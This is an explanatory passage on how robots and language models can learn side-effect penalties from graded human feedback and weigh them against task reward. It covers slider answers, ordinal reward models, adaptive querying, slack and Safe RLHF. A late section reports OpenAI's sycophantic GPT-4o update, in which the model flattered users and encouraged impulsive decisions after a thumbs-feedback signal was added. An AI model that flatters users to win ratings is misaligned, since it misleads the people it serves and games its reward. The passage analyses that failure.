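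Real people's slider answers are too noisy for a single answer to be treated as an equality. From a pilot with three people, Wilde and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the answers at 0.35. At that noise level, an answer that should be 0.4 would usually fall between −0.3 and the upper end of the slider. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would require averaging about 49 independent answers, and saturation would still bias the average.

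In simulation, the slider captured users' preferences more accurately than a three-way choice (first path, second path or about equal). The simulated users had preferences over ten features of a car's driving, such as smoothness and distance to another car, and answered 20 questions with a noise level of 0.1. Accuracy was measured by alignment, which is 1 if the learned weights on the features are exactly proportional to the true ones. When the robot picked the pairs of paths whose answers were expected to remove the most uncertainty (information-gain queries), alignment was 0.77 with choices and 0.86 with the slider. (The paper's appendix gives 0.79 and 0.90 for the same experiment.) With random pairs, alignment was 0.64 with choices and 0.75 with the slider.

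The robot's behaviour improved much less. With information-gain queries, the best path under the learned weights earned 97 per cent of the possible reward with choices and 100 per cent with the slider.

Studies with people had a similar result. Participants trained a robot to serve a drink, answering ten questions per method. One study, with 18 participants, compared slider and choice answers on random pairs and also tested the slider with information-gain queries. The other, with 14 participants, compared the two answer types only on information-gain queries. In both studies, the slider model predicted further answers from the same person much better than the choice model did. In the smaller study, it assigned those answers about 5.6 times the probability that the choice model did, averaged geometrically over answers.

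Yet using the slider did not make people significantly happier with the robot's final path. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.6 with the slider and 3.9 with choices when the pairs were random, and 4.5 with the slider and 4.2 with choices when the robot picked informative pairs. Wilde and colleagues' explanation is that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good path. The slider's extra information mostly concerned comparisons between paths the robot would never take. People found choices easier and didn't consider the slider more expressive. The test of prediction used slider questions, which could favour the slider, but its advantage persisted when the test included some three-way choices.

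### Graded preferences in language models

Developers of language models face the same decision when they train a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to score answers. Meta's Llama team, for example, asked annotators whether the preferred answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. For Llama 3, the team merged the top two grades and discarded comparisons given the other two.

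Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue for keeping all the grades. They turn each into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better", and train the model to minimise

$$-Z\log P_\theta-(1-Z)\log(1-P_\theta)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model's probability that the first answer is better. With yes/no labels this is the standard loss. The one assumption is that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer.

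Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first answer. A yes/no label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. On a three-grade scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the label can instead be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. If the scale has a grade at 0.8, every label can be 0.8, and the variance is then zero. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage by showing that Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise, is never higher with graded labels than with yes/no labels.

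They tested the idea by fine-tuning two small language models as reward models. The figures below are accuracies on a benchmark that differs from the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the third grade, as in the calculation for the rug's owner. On data like the training set, all four kinds of label gave between 93 and 94 per cent accuracy.

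A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of examples the same. Making a quarter of the pairs ties raised Gemma's accuracy on the benchmark from 83.2 to 84.9 per cent but left Llama's almost unchanged. It had a much larger effect on the predicted strength of preferences, with Llama's loss against the exact probabilities falling from 1.04 to 0.33. Ties evidently help a model predict how close a comparison is, even when they don't help it pick the winner.

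The grades in these experiments came from a larger reward model rather than from people. The researchers drew them from the model's probabilities in a way that satisfies their assumption exactly. Real annotators have their own cut-points, so their grades may not average out as the assumption requires. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the answer. That would help with calibration, but the grade would then measure how many people agree rather than how much better the answer is. If everybody prefers a clean rug both to one with a faint mark and to a burnt one, both pairs would get a label of 1, even though the burn is worse.

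*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* made a broader comparison in 2025, but had no yes/no condition. It simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, on ten control tasks. Another kind, descriptive feedback, gives a value to a whole cluster of similar situations and actions, as if the owner said how bad it is to push boxes over rugs. When the feedback was free of errors, descriptions and comparisons between described clusters generally worked best, but there were exceptions, such as a swimming robot that learned best from demonstrations.

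The simulated describer had an advantage because it gave the true average reward of each cluster, while the rater gave only one of ten levels. The levels were equally wide, so the ratings avoided the spacing problem of real grades. Each dataset contained 10,000 clips or clusters, far more than any household would judge. For side effects, the most useful idea here may be to ask about each kind of damage once instead of about every instance.

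### Letting the robot choose the question

If an owner will answer only a few questions, the robot should ask the ones that matter. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) focuses comparison questions on objectives the robot's reward leaves underspecified, such as keeping a mug away from a laptop, and its user study tests whether explaining a question's purpose improves the learned reward. In *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose both where to ask and what kind of answer to request. A preprint from December 2024 and a journal article from February 2026, both titled *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, develop the method further.

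The robot can ask for plain approval or for annotated approval, in which the person also says whether a disapproved action is mild or severe. It can also ask for corrections, with or without severity, or for a demonstration. In later versions, it can ask the person to choose between two actions. Any unacceptable action without a stated severity counts as severe.

To decide where to ask, the robot groups states with similar features, for instance all those with a vase on a carpet. It asks at least one question in every group and asks more in groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. In the journal article, the measure of contradiction is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

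$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{l} p(l)\log\frac{p(l)}{q(l)}$$

The sum runs over the labels "none", "mild" and "severe". For a given state, $p(l)$ is the share of actions with label $l$ in the feedback, and $q(l)$ is the share the robot predicted. The divergence is zero when the shares match.

In the article's example, the robot predicts that all four actions in a state are harmless, but the feedback marks one of them as severe. The shares of harmless, mild and severe actions are (0.75, 0, 0.25) in the feedback and (1, 0, 0) in the prediction. The divergence is infinite because the robot gave "severe" a probability of zero, so a working program has to replace the zero with a small probability. With 0.01 each for "mild" and "severe", the divergence is about 0.6.

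The measure also does not depend on which action is harmful. If the robot expects severe damage from turning left and the feedback shows that it comes from turning right, both sets of shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the divergence is zero even though the robot is wrong about two of the four actions.

### Does the formula reward a large divergence?

After choosing the states, the robot picks the format $f$ with the highest value of

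$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person answers in format $f$, $C(f)$ is the effort of answering in it, $t$ is the number of the current round and $n_f$ is the number of times she has answered in that format. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The square-root term makes the robot try formats it has rarely used. $V_f$ is the average divergence between the feedback and the robot's predictions after it has learned from the latest answers.

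A larger divergence lowers a format's score because $V_f$ is in the denominator. With a response probability of 0.6 and a cost of 7, the first term is 0.86 when the divergence is 0.1 but only 0.17 when it is 0.5. Yet in the journal article, Anand and colleagues call $V_f$ the information gain and say the method maximises it. The 2024 workshop paper resolves this contradiction by defining information gain as the inverse of the divergence, and explains that a lower divergence means the feedback helped the robot learn.

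So the formula is consistent with the original definition, and the later name is misleading. The rule is still questionable, because divergence after training can be low either because the robot learned a lot or because it had nothing to learn. For example, if the owner approves several harmless moves that the robot already expected to be harmless, the predictions match the feedback perfectly, $V_f$ is close to zero, and the format gets a very high score even though the robot learned nothing from it.

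### Why adding severity to approval made no difference

The preprint tests the method on four simulated problems. In the first, a robot crosses a city where driving over grass is mild damage and driving over grass with puddles is severe. In the second, breaking a vase on a carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. In the third, a robot pushes a box through hazard zones and can avoid damage by wrapping the box first. The fourth is the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. Every collision in Freeway is severe, so the game can't show whether grades help.

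The adaptive method did at least as well as the alternatives. In the workshop paper's version of the vase problem with unavoidable damage, it averaged 0.66 mild and 1.33 severe side effects per run, compared with 6.78 and 4.83 for a robot that learned nothing about them. But avoiding damage sometimes took a lot of extra work. In the journal article's city problem, the adaptive robot's trip had an average cost of 64.8, compared with 36.1 for the robot that ignored damage and 51.4 for one that knew all the penalties from the start.

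Plain and annotated approval performed about the same, which seems to count against grades. The workshop paper's figures for learning from a single format in the vase problem with unavoidable damage help to explain this. An F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Format | Assumed chance of an answer | Assumed effort | F1, mild | F1, severe | Accuracy |
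|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.50 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 69.1% |
| Approval with severity | 0.60 | 7 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 69.1% |
| Corrections | 0.70 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 76.6% |
| Corrections with severity | 0.65 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 96.3% |
| Demonstrations | 0.60 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 65.3% |

The robot trained on annotated approval received information about mild damage, unlike the one trained on plain approval. But it never identified a case of mild damage correctly, so the grades could not improve its plan.

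The failure was more complete in the box-pushing problem. With either form of approval, the model was 61.6 per cent accurate, with an F1 score of 0.76 for harmless actions and zero for both kinds of damage. A model that predicts "none" for every action would get the same scores when 61.6 per cent of actions are harmless, so both robots had in effect learned that nothing they did was harmful.

A likely reason is that approval questions concern randomly chosen actions, most of which do no damage, so the model gets few mild cases and does best by predicting the most common label. Anand and Saisubramanian note that approval needs more samples than corrections do. The shortage of mild cases doesn't fully explain why the two approval formats had identical scores in every problem, and a mistake in the code may have kept the severity labels from reaching the model.

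Corrections are a fairer test of grades, and there the severity labels raised accuracy from 77 to 96 per cent in the problem in the table and from 70 to 92 per cent in box pushing. This is the most direct evidence here that grades can improve a model of side effects, but it comes from simulated people whose severity labels were always correct.

### The test with people

The 2026 journal article adds a study in which 30 people taught a real robot arm to deliver a toy and a rigid box without hitting fragile objects. Each person tried four ways of choosing questions. The average penalty from collisions was 3.8 with the adaptive method, 5.0 with an older method that chooses a format according to how reliable the person seems, 10.5 when the robot always asked for demonstrations, and 11.6 when it picked the states at random. The difference between the adaptive and older methods was about one standard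 error, so this result is not strong evidence that the adaptive method is better than the older one.

The study doesn't show whether people's grades help, because it didn't test either annotated format. Participants could approve, correct, demonstrate or pick the safer of two actions. None of these let them say whether a collision was mild or severe, though the task included both.

Participants' workload ratings cast doubt on the effort assumed in the simulations. Plain approval took the most effort of any format in the simulations, but participants found it the least demanding, with an average workload of 2.1 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for demonstrations. The simulations also assumed that annotated approval takes less effort than plain approval and is more likely to get an answer, although it requires the same judgement plus a severity rating. With these assumptions, and the same divergence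 for both formats, the first term of the selection formula is 54 per cent higher for annotated approval. The effort real people need could easily reverse that difference.

### When a grade is worth asking for

The adaptive method looks for places where the robot's predictions are wrong, but a wrong prediction matters only if it changes what the robot does. For example, if no sensible route crosses a puddle, the robot's route will be the same whether crossing it would be mildly or severely bad.

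Wilde and colleagues tested a way of choosing questions that is closer to this idea. Their "max regret" queries show two paths, each the best for some plausible user, picked so that mistaking one user for the other would lose the most reward. After five slider questions, max regret had learned the weights less accurately than information gain, with an alignment of 0.57 compared with 0.62. But the robot chose a better path with max regret, earning 96 per cent of the possible reward compared with 92, because it had learned more about the preferences that affected its choice.

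This suggests that the robot should ask for a grade only where the answer could change its plan. Suppose the robot has seen the owner object to a stain and thinks the stain is equally likely to be mild (a penalty of 5) or severe (a penalty of 10). The direct route takes 10 steps and leaves one stain, and the robot adds the penalty to its step count.

| Length of the clean route | Best plan if the stain is mild | Best plan if it is severe | Could a grade change the plan? |
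|---|---|---|---|
| 14 steps | Go round | Go round | No |
| 17 steps | Cross the rug | Go round | Yes |
| 24 steps | Cross the rug | Cross the rug | No |

A grade is useful only for the 17-step route. Without one, the robot expects crossing to total 17.5, from 10 steps plus an average penalty of 7.5, so it goes round. If it knew the severity, it would cross when the stain is mild, for a total of 15, and go round when it is severe, for a total of 17. The average would then be 16, so knowing the severity is worth one step per delivery.

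The owner's answers are noisy, so a real grade is worth less than a noise-free one. With the cut-points and noise from the earlier example, she calls a severe stain "severe" 84 per cent of the time and a mild one "severe" 7 per cent of the time. If the robot goes round only when she says "severe", its expected loss is 16.3 steps per delivery, which makes one graded answer worth about 0.7 steps. Another yes/no answer would help less. She approves of the mild stain 31 per cent of the time and almost never approves of the severe one, so if the robot crosses only when she approves, its expected loss is 16.7 steps and the answer is worth 0.3 steps.

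Across a hundred deliveries, one grade saves about 70 steps and one thumbs-up or thumbs-down saves about 31. Asking for a grade is therefore better unless giving it takes her more than about 39 steps' worth of extra effort. On the 14-step and 24-step routes, neither answer saves any steps.

The rule depends on the range of severities the robot considers possible. The robot can decide about the 24-step route without asking only because it assumes that a severe stain can't be worse than 10. If the stain could be as bad as 30, crossing might carry a total penalty of 40, and the clean route would be much better. Asking for another grade wouldn't help, because the owner would call the stain "severe" either way. The robot would have to ask whether keeping the rug clean is worth fourteen extra steps.

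## Weighing the penalty against the task reward

Grades can show that one stain is twice as bad as another, but they can't show how many extra steps a robot should take to avoid either one. The task reward is measured in steps and the penalty in how badly rugs are stained, so someone has to choose how to convert between them, for example by deciding that a penalty of 5 equals five steps.

Designers usually weigh the penalty against the task reward in one of three ways. They can assign each stain a penalty and add it to the step count, put the task first and allow the robot a fixed amount of extra time to avoid damage, or limit the damage and learn the penalty during training. Each approach requires people to supply a different number.

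### The smallest penalty that changes the route

Suppose a detour takes $D$ extra steps and avoids $n$ occurrences of a side effect, each with a penalty of $p$. A robot that adds penalties to its step count takes the detour when the penalties it avoids, $np$, are greater than $D$, so the penalty has to satisfy

$$p > \frac{D}{n}$$

For the robot to take a detour that adds six steps and spares two cells of rug, the penalty per cell must be more than 3. Any higher penalty, even a million, produces the same detour, so a designer who sees the robot take it learns only that the penalty is above 3.

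The usual fixed penalty for a disapproved action, $k=10$, easily passes this test. But it would make the robot too slow, because the robot would accept any detour of fewer than 20 steps to keep the two cells clean, even though avoiding two mild stains is worth only ten steps.

Discounting changes how large the penalty must be to alter the robot's route. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and crosses the rug on the fifth and sixth, while the way round takes 16. With a discount factor of 0.95, the six extra steps count as only 3.2 because they come at the end, and the two stains count as 1.6 because they come earlier. The smallest penalty that changes the route therefore falls from 3 to about 2. With a penalty of 2.5, this robot would go round the rug, but a robot that doesn't discount would still drive over it.

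### A penalty large enough to guarantee avoidance

$D/n$ depends on the floor plan, so a designer who wants one penalty for every house might look for a value that always works. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive such a value for unsafe states that end the task, like a robot driving into lava. Their "Minmax penalty" is meant to be the smallest that makes the best policy avoid unsafe states as reliably as possible, whatever the rewards elsewhere. Written as a reward, it is

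$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{L}{C}\right\}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. $L$ is the diameter of the environment, which is the longest expected time to finish under any policy that is sure to finish. $C$ is controllability, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. The penalty must be larger when the agent has less control.

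In their smallest example, one action from the start state leads straight into an unsafe state and the other reaches the goal in two steps. Each step gives a reward of −1. Without an added penalty, the agent prefers the unsafe state because it ends the task after one step instead of two. To make the agent avoid it, the reward for entering it has to be below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, $(-1-0)\times 2/1=-2$.

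The paper proves that the best policy is safe for any reward below the bound. Its converse claim, that any reward above the bound makes the best policy unsafe, is too strong. In a version of the same example where moves have random outcomes, a smaller penalty calculated from controllability alone still produced safe policies when the outcomes were close to pure chance.

An agent can't easily measure $L$ and $C$ in practice, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have it track the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and use the difference as the penalty. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the run. Two established methods that limit collisions still failed fairly often, even with the limit set at zero. The robot with the learned penalty failed far less often but also collected less reward.

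*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a related result for agents whose training also rewards them for keeping their actions varied. For any tolerated level of risk above zero, there is a finite penalty beyond which the best policy stays within that level. The theorem gives no formula for this penalty.

A guarantee of this kind suits damage that nobody would accept to save time. For a rug, the penalty it requires depends on the length of the detour. If the only clean route takes 90 extra steps, the penalty must be above 90 to guarantee a clean rug, whether the stain would be faint or ruinous. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all unsafe states as equally bad, although breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. They suggest scaling the penalty by degree of harm in future work, which would again require the designer to know how severe each harm is.

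### Putting the task first

The slack method avoids setting a price on stains. It comes from Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. "Lexicographic" means that the objectives have an order, as letters do in a dictionary, so the second matters only among options that are good enough on the first. Slack, $\delta$, defines "good enough". If $V_T^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the task value of policy $\pi$ from the start and $V_T^{*}(s_0)$ is the best possible, the robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those that satisfy

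$$V_T^{*}(s_0)-V_T^{\pi}(s_0)\le\delta$$

An owner can state the slack in the task's own units, for instance "up to three extra steps per delivery", without saying what a stain is worth. Wray and colleagues also let the order of the objectives depend on the situation. In their example of a partly self-driving car, a tired driver's first objective is to use roads where the car can drive itself and the second is to reduce travel time, with no slack. An alert driver puts travel time first and perhaps allows some slack.

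Saisubramanian and colleagues give a procedure for finding the smallest slack that lets a robot avoid all side effects. The robot first plans the best route for the task alone. It then removes every action that has a side effect and plans again. The slack is the difference in value between the two plans. If the best route takes 20 steps and the best route without side effects takes 23, the slack is 3.

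The procedure requires knowing which actions do damage, but not how much, so strict yes/no approval is enough. Lenient approval is not, because the robot would remove only the actions with severe effects, and the resulting slack might be too small to avoid the mild ones. With a learned penalty, someone also has to choose the level below which an action counts as harmless, because a random forest seldom predicts exactly zero for every harmless action.

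When no clean route exists, the second plan fails and the procedure returns an infinite slack. The user then has to choose a value, as she does when the calculated slack is more than she will tolerate. In experiments with unavoidable damage, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15 per cent of the expected task cost, or three steps on a 20-step route, because the slack for problems with avoidable damage had usually been no higher. This is a reasonable default for an experiment, but it is based on the length of detours in other rooms and not on how many extra steps this owner would accept to reduce the damage to her rug.

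They also tested what happens when the slack is too small, by running the robots with 40 to 100 per cent of the calculated value on problems where damage was avoidable. More slack tended to reduce the damage, and task time changed little. The gradual decline in damage suggests that the test rooms offered compromises, or that some rooms needed less slack than others. If the only routes were a 20-step one across the rug and a 23-step one around it, a robot that always follows the same route would do the same damage at 40 per cent of the slack as at 90.

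A robot with slack will use all of it if that reduces the expected damage even slightly. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that can avoid all damage if its slack is half the optimal task value, but has an expected penalty of 3 if its slack is a quarter. On a 20-step route, the larger slack would allow five more steps to avoid that penalty. A robot that minimizes the sum of steps and penalties would not take those steps, but a robot with the larger slack would. The robot gives no weight to extra time within its slack and won't exceed the slack to prevent any amount of damage, and few owners would describe their own preferences that way.

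Some owners might refuse any delay to protect a rug, however short the delay and however bad the stain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward number can represent a person's preferences in a Markov decision process, and two are needed, with the second used only to break ties in the first. These owners have preferences of that kind. An owner who would wait three steps but not thirty does have an exchange rate between delay and stains, which slack only approximates.

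### How much slack each move gets

The robot chooses one action at a time, so it needs a rule for spending its slack along the way. Wray and colleagues allow an action for the second objective only if it loses no more than

$$\eta=(1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

compared with the best action for the task in that state. This is a worst-case bound. If every action lost the full $\eta$, the discounted total would be $\eta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\eta/(1-\gamma)=\delta$, so the robot can never exceed its slack.

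With $\gamma=0.95$, each action may lose 5 per cent of the slack, which is 0.15 steps for the routes of 20 and 23 steps. Discounting shrinks the slack to about 1.0, because the extra steps come at the end, and so reduces the allowance for each action to 0.05. But the robot can't take a fraction of a step, so to follow the clean route it must at some point make a move that wastes at least one whole step. This close to the goal, that move loses at least 0.3 even after discounting. The rule therefore forbids the clean route that the slack was calculated to permit. With an allowance of 0.05, the robot could waste a step only when it was about 58 steps or more from the goal.

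Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax this bound in practice. The planner in the box-pushing experiments was probably less strict than the formula, since it avoided damage with the calculated slack. Anyone who implements the formula literally may see the robot ignore the rug and wrongly conclude that the learned penalty is too small.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, make the same criticism in general terms. They write that rules of this kind restrict actions too much and can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. Instead, they apply the slack once, to the expected cost of the whole task from the start. This is a constrained planning problem, which linear programming can solve exactly. They also add a search method that often avoids examining most of the states.

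The best policy may be randomised. Suppose the owner allows an average slack of 1.5 steps and the clean route takes three more steps than the route across the rug. A robot that always takes the same route has to cross the rug every time, but one that randomly goes round on half of its deliveries stays within the average and halves the damage. Finding the best policy without randomisation is also much harder computationally (NP-hard). On a simulated search-and-rescue task, Miura and colleagues found that the older rule produced sudden jumps in time and fuel use as the slack changed, while the exact method balanced the two more smoothly.

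Randomising also affects a drawback of weighted sums. Consider three routes:

| Route | Steps | Stains |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 4 |
| Middle | 16 | 2 |
| Clean | 20 | 0 |

A robot that adds up steps and penalties will never take the middle route, though it is a sensible compromise, because it beats the direct route only if the penalty per stain is above 3 and the clean route only if the penalty is below 2. Wray and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy under a lexicographic ordering may not be the best under any choice of weights. A robot with a slack of six steps picks the middle route if it has to follow one route every time. If it may randomise, it does better to take the direct route on 40 per cent of deliveries and the clean one on 60 per cent, which also averages 16 steps but only 1.6 stains. The owner may still prefer the middle route, because the mixture sometimes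 leaves her with four stains at once.

### Limiting the damage

A designer can also turn the problem round by limiting the side effects and asking for the best task reward within that limit. The standard method for this uses a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which is a penalty weight that changes during training. If $J_R$ is the expected task reward, $J_C$ the expected damage and $b$ the limit, the agent maximises

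$$J_R-\lambda\,(J_C-b)$$

while a second rule raises $\lambda$ whenever the damage is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the damage is below.

In the earlier example, the routes take 20 and 23 steps, and the shorter one leaves one stain. Suppose the limit is one stain for every two deliveries. While $\lambda$ is below 3, the robot always crosses the rug, so it breaks the limit and $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ is above 3, the robot always goes round and $\lambda$ falls. As a result, $\lambda$ hovers around $D/n = 3$, the smallest penalty that changes the route, without anyone having to calculate it.

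$\lambda$ therefore depends on how much task reward the agent gives up to meet the limit in this room, and doesn't measure severity. If the clean route took 30 steps, $\lambda$ would settle around 10, even though the rug and the stain were the same.

If the rug runs from wall to wall and the limit is zero, $\lambda$ rises until the robot stops delivering, or rises without end if the robot has to deliver. *The Weakest Link* (2026) addresses this case in a method for training language models under a worst-case cost limit. As its penalty grows towards infinity, only policies with zero probability of breaking the limit keep a finite value. If no policy can meet the limit, every policy's value goes to minus infinity, and the penalty can no longer distinguish between them. Slack avoids this problem because it measures loss relative to the best achievable result. Miura and colleagues prove that,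 under the usual assumptions, a problem with slack always has a best policy that reaches the goal.

### Safe RLHF: a learned cost with a zero point

The best-known use of a Lagrange multiplier with human feedback is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model on one score learned from people's preferences. *Safe RLHF* splits that score into a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm.

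Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violations or self-harm. They then made two comparisons of answers to the same question, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Separating these judgements made the task clearer. Annotators agreed 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

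The cost model, $C$, learns from the labels and the comparisons together. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, its loss is the average of

$$-\log g\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log g\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log g\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where $g$ is again the logistic function and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the other. The remaining two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. If two answers have costs of 3 and 1, the model gives an 88 per cent probability that a person would call the first more harmful, and a 95 per cent probability that she would label it unsafe.

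Comparisons alone can't set the zero point, because they depend only on differences in cost. The safety labels set it, because each label is treated as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero. In the threshold model, this puts zero at the disapproval threshold rather than at "no harm", so harmless answers have negative costs. The comparisons give the order of the answers and, through the logistic function, the distances between them, in units set by how inconsistent people's judgments are. They don't determine how much helpfulness is worth giving up for a given reduction in cost.

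Dai and colleagues originally aimed to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero. Training can't easily guarantee this, so they limit the average cost instead. Safe answers can have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines an individual answer as safe only if its cost is at or below zero, so the tenth answer is unsafe. Dai and colleagues can make the limit on the average stricter, and they lowered it from 0 in the first round of training to −3 in the next two.

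The multiplier follows the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average cost}-\text{limit})$$

With $\lambda=1$, a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ to 1.08. The training step then weights helpfulness by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and harm by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the two count equally at $\lambda=1$, and harm gets 80 per cent of the weight at $\lambda=4$.

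Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Human judges rated 53.1 per cent of the original model's answers to the test questions as harmful, compared with 2.5 per cent of the final model's, and also found the final model more helpful. Some of this improvement must come from the data, because each round used new labels, and from the second round on the researchers added questions designed to provoke harmful answers.

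Safe RLHF also compares its adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness, while those of 0.5 and below sacrificed safety. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier. The comparison has a gap because it includes no weight between 2 and 5. Once the multiplier settles, it is also a fixed weight, so its advantage must come from finding a better value or from changing the weight during training. Either way, the designer avoids a search in which it takes a lot of work to discover that a weight is wrong.

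Dai and colleagues also tried using the output of a plain safe/unsafe classifier, which learns only from yes/no labels, as the cost. Training then reduced harm much less than it did with the full cost model. The full model also learns from comparisons which of two unsafe answers is worse. Training with it therefore favors replacing a very harmful answer with a less harmful one, even if the new answer is still unsafe.

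Later work has kept the separate cost and mostly changed how the limit works. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for $\lambda$ in models that also take images, and sorts its training data by level of harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes its answer. It also describes another 2026 method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs to address the problem of safe answers offsetting harmful ones. With all of these changes, a person still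 has to choose the limit.

### When a thumbs signal outweighs the rest

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after changing the mix of signals in its reward. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

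OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the thumbs signal probably made the shift worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

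The arithmetic is the same as for the rug. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. The flattering answer gets the higher total once the thumbs signal has more than 2.5 times the main signal's weight, even though the main signal hasn't changed. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights or separate the thumbs signal's effect from that of the other changes, so we can't tell from this case how much weight was too much.

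The OpenAI case does show how hard such a mistake can be to notice. Most of the company's tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to distort the model. Similarly, an owner who approves of deliveries that hide a stain would give a robot equally good marks in training and in testing.

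### What each method needs, and how errors show

| Method | Number people must supply | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Steps that one occurrence is worth | The robot does damage that a short detour would have avoided | The robot takes very long detours or stops working |
| Slack | Steps the task may lose | The robot stays on the damaging route | The robot spends many steps on small improvements |
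| Limit on damage | Average damage allowed per task | The robot becomes slow or can't finish | The robot does damage up to the limit, even if one extra step would prevent it |

All three methods also need a penalty for each side effect, but errors in those penalties affect them differently. Suppose the designer doubles every penalty by mistake. A robot using a weighted sum will take detours up to twice as long as it should. A robot using slack will behave as before, since the routes keep their order. With a limit of 2.5 per delivery, a robot that could have left a mild stain on half of its deliveries may now leave one on only a quarter, since each stain counts as 10 instead of 5. If the limit is zero, doubling makes no difference.

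Slack therefore protects the robot from a wrong overall scale for the penalties, but not from wrong ratios between them, such as when strict yes/no labels give mild and severe stains the same penalty. An owner who allows a delivery to take three extra steps also hasn't told the robot whether avoiding one stain is worth three steps to her or thirty.

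## Finding the exchange rate by asking about trade-offs

An owner's thumbs-down is hard to convert into steps or minutes because she hasn't said which delivery she expected instead. A designer can remove this uncertainty by including the alternative in the question, such as by asking whether she would accept the stain if the job finished ten minutes sooner than by the clean route.

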